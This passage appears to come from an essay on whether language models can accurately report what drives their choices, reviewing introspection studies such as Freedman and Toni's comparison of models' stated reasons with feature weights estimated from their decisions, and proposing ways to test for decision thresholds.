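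These reports may still not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training a model on Macbeth's choices could also have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as that he likes low ceilings, which it then retrieves when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. For questions about standby considerations, a report's source matters less than whether the report correctly predicts what the model would choose in other circumstances.

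In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied preferences that models already had. Models from four families, with and without extended reasoning, were given pairs of drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four features. The models chose one option from each pair and named the feature that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each feature from earlier choices, then multiplied it by the difference between the two options' ratings on that feature to find which feature contributed most to the choice.

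Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.6, and that the other features are equal. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 1.0 in its favour. Drug B is two levels better on safety, which adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The model should lean towards B, mainly because of safety. Averaged over all the models and topics, such calculations predicted the choice 80 per cent of the time, but the model named the main feature according to the calculation only 61 per cent of the time. Models hardly ever named an obviously irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reasons were plausible more often than they were right.

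Like Morris and colleagues' experiments on people, these two studies are more informative about standby control than the experiments with hints. But they assume that every feature counts in proportion to its size. Freedman and Toni's calculation treats a fall in safety from high to medium as equal to one from medium to low. If a model ignored safety until it was low, and then refused the drug whatever its other merits, a single weight would make safety look moderately important at every level.

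Researchers could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' method to look for a threshold by training a model on the choices of a character who, like Ana, has a four-hour threshold. They would then ask the model how time affects these decisions, and compare its answer with its choices when a favour takes one hour, two hours and six. If the answer was that time matters only above four hours, and the choices matched, the answer would be correct.

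But this wouldn't show that time was on standby for the shorter favours. The model might assess the time in every case and find it acceptable, as the unconscious view says Ana does. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model and check whether the time affects how it processes a one-hour request. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) begins to do something similar for self-reports. It uses models trained on artificial preferences like Macbeth's, and claims that researchers can measure whether a report is grounded in the decision process without looking at what the model says.
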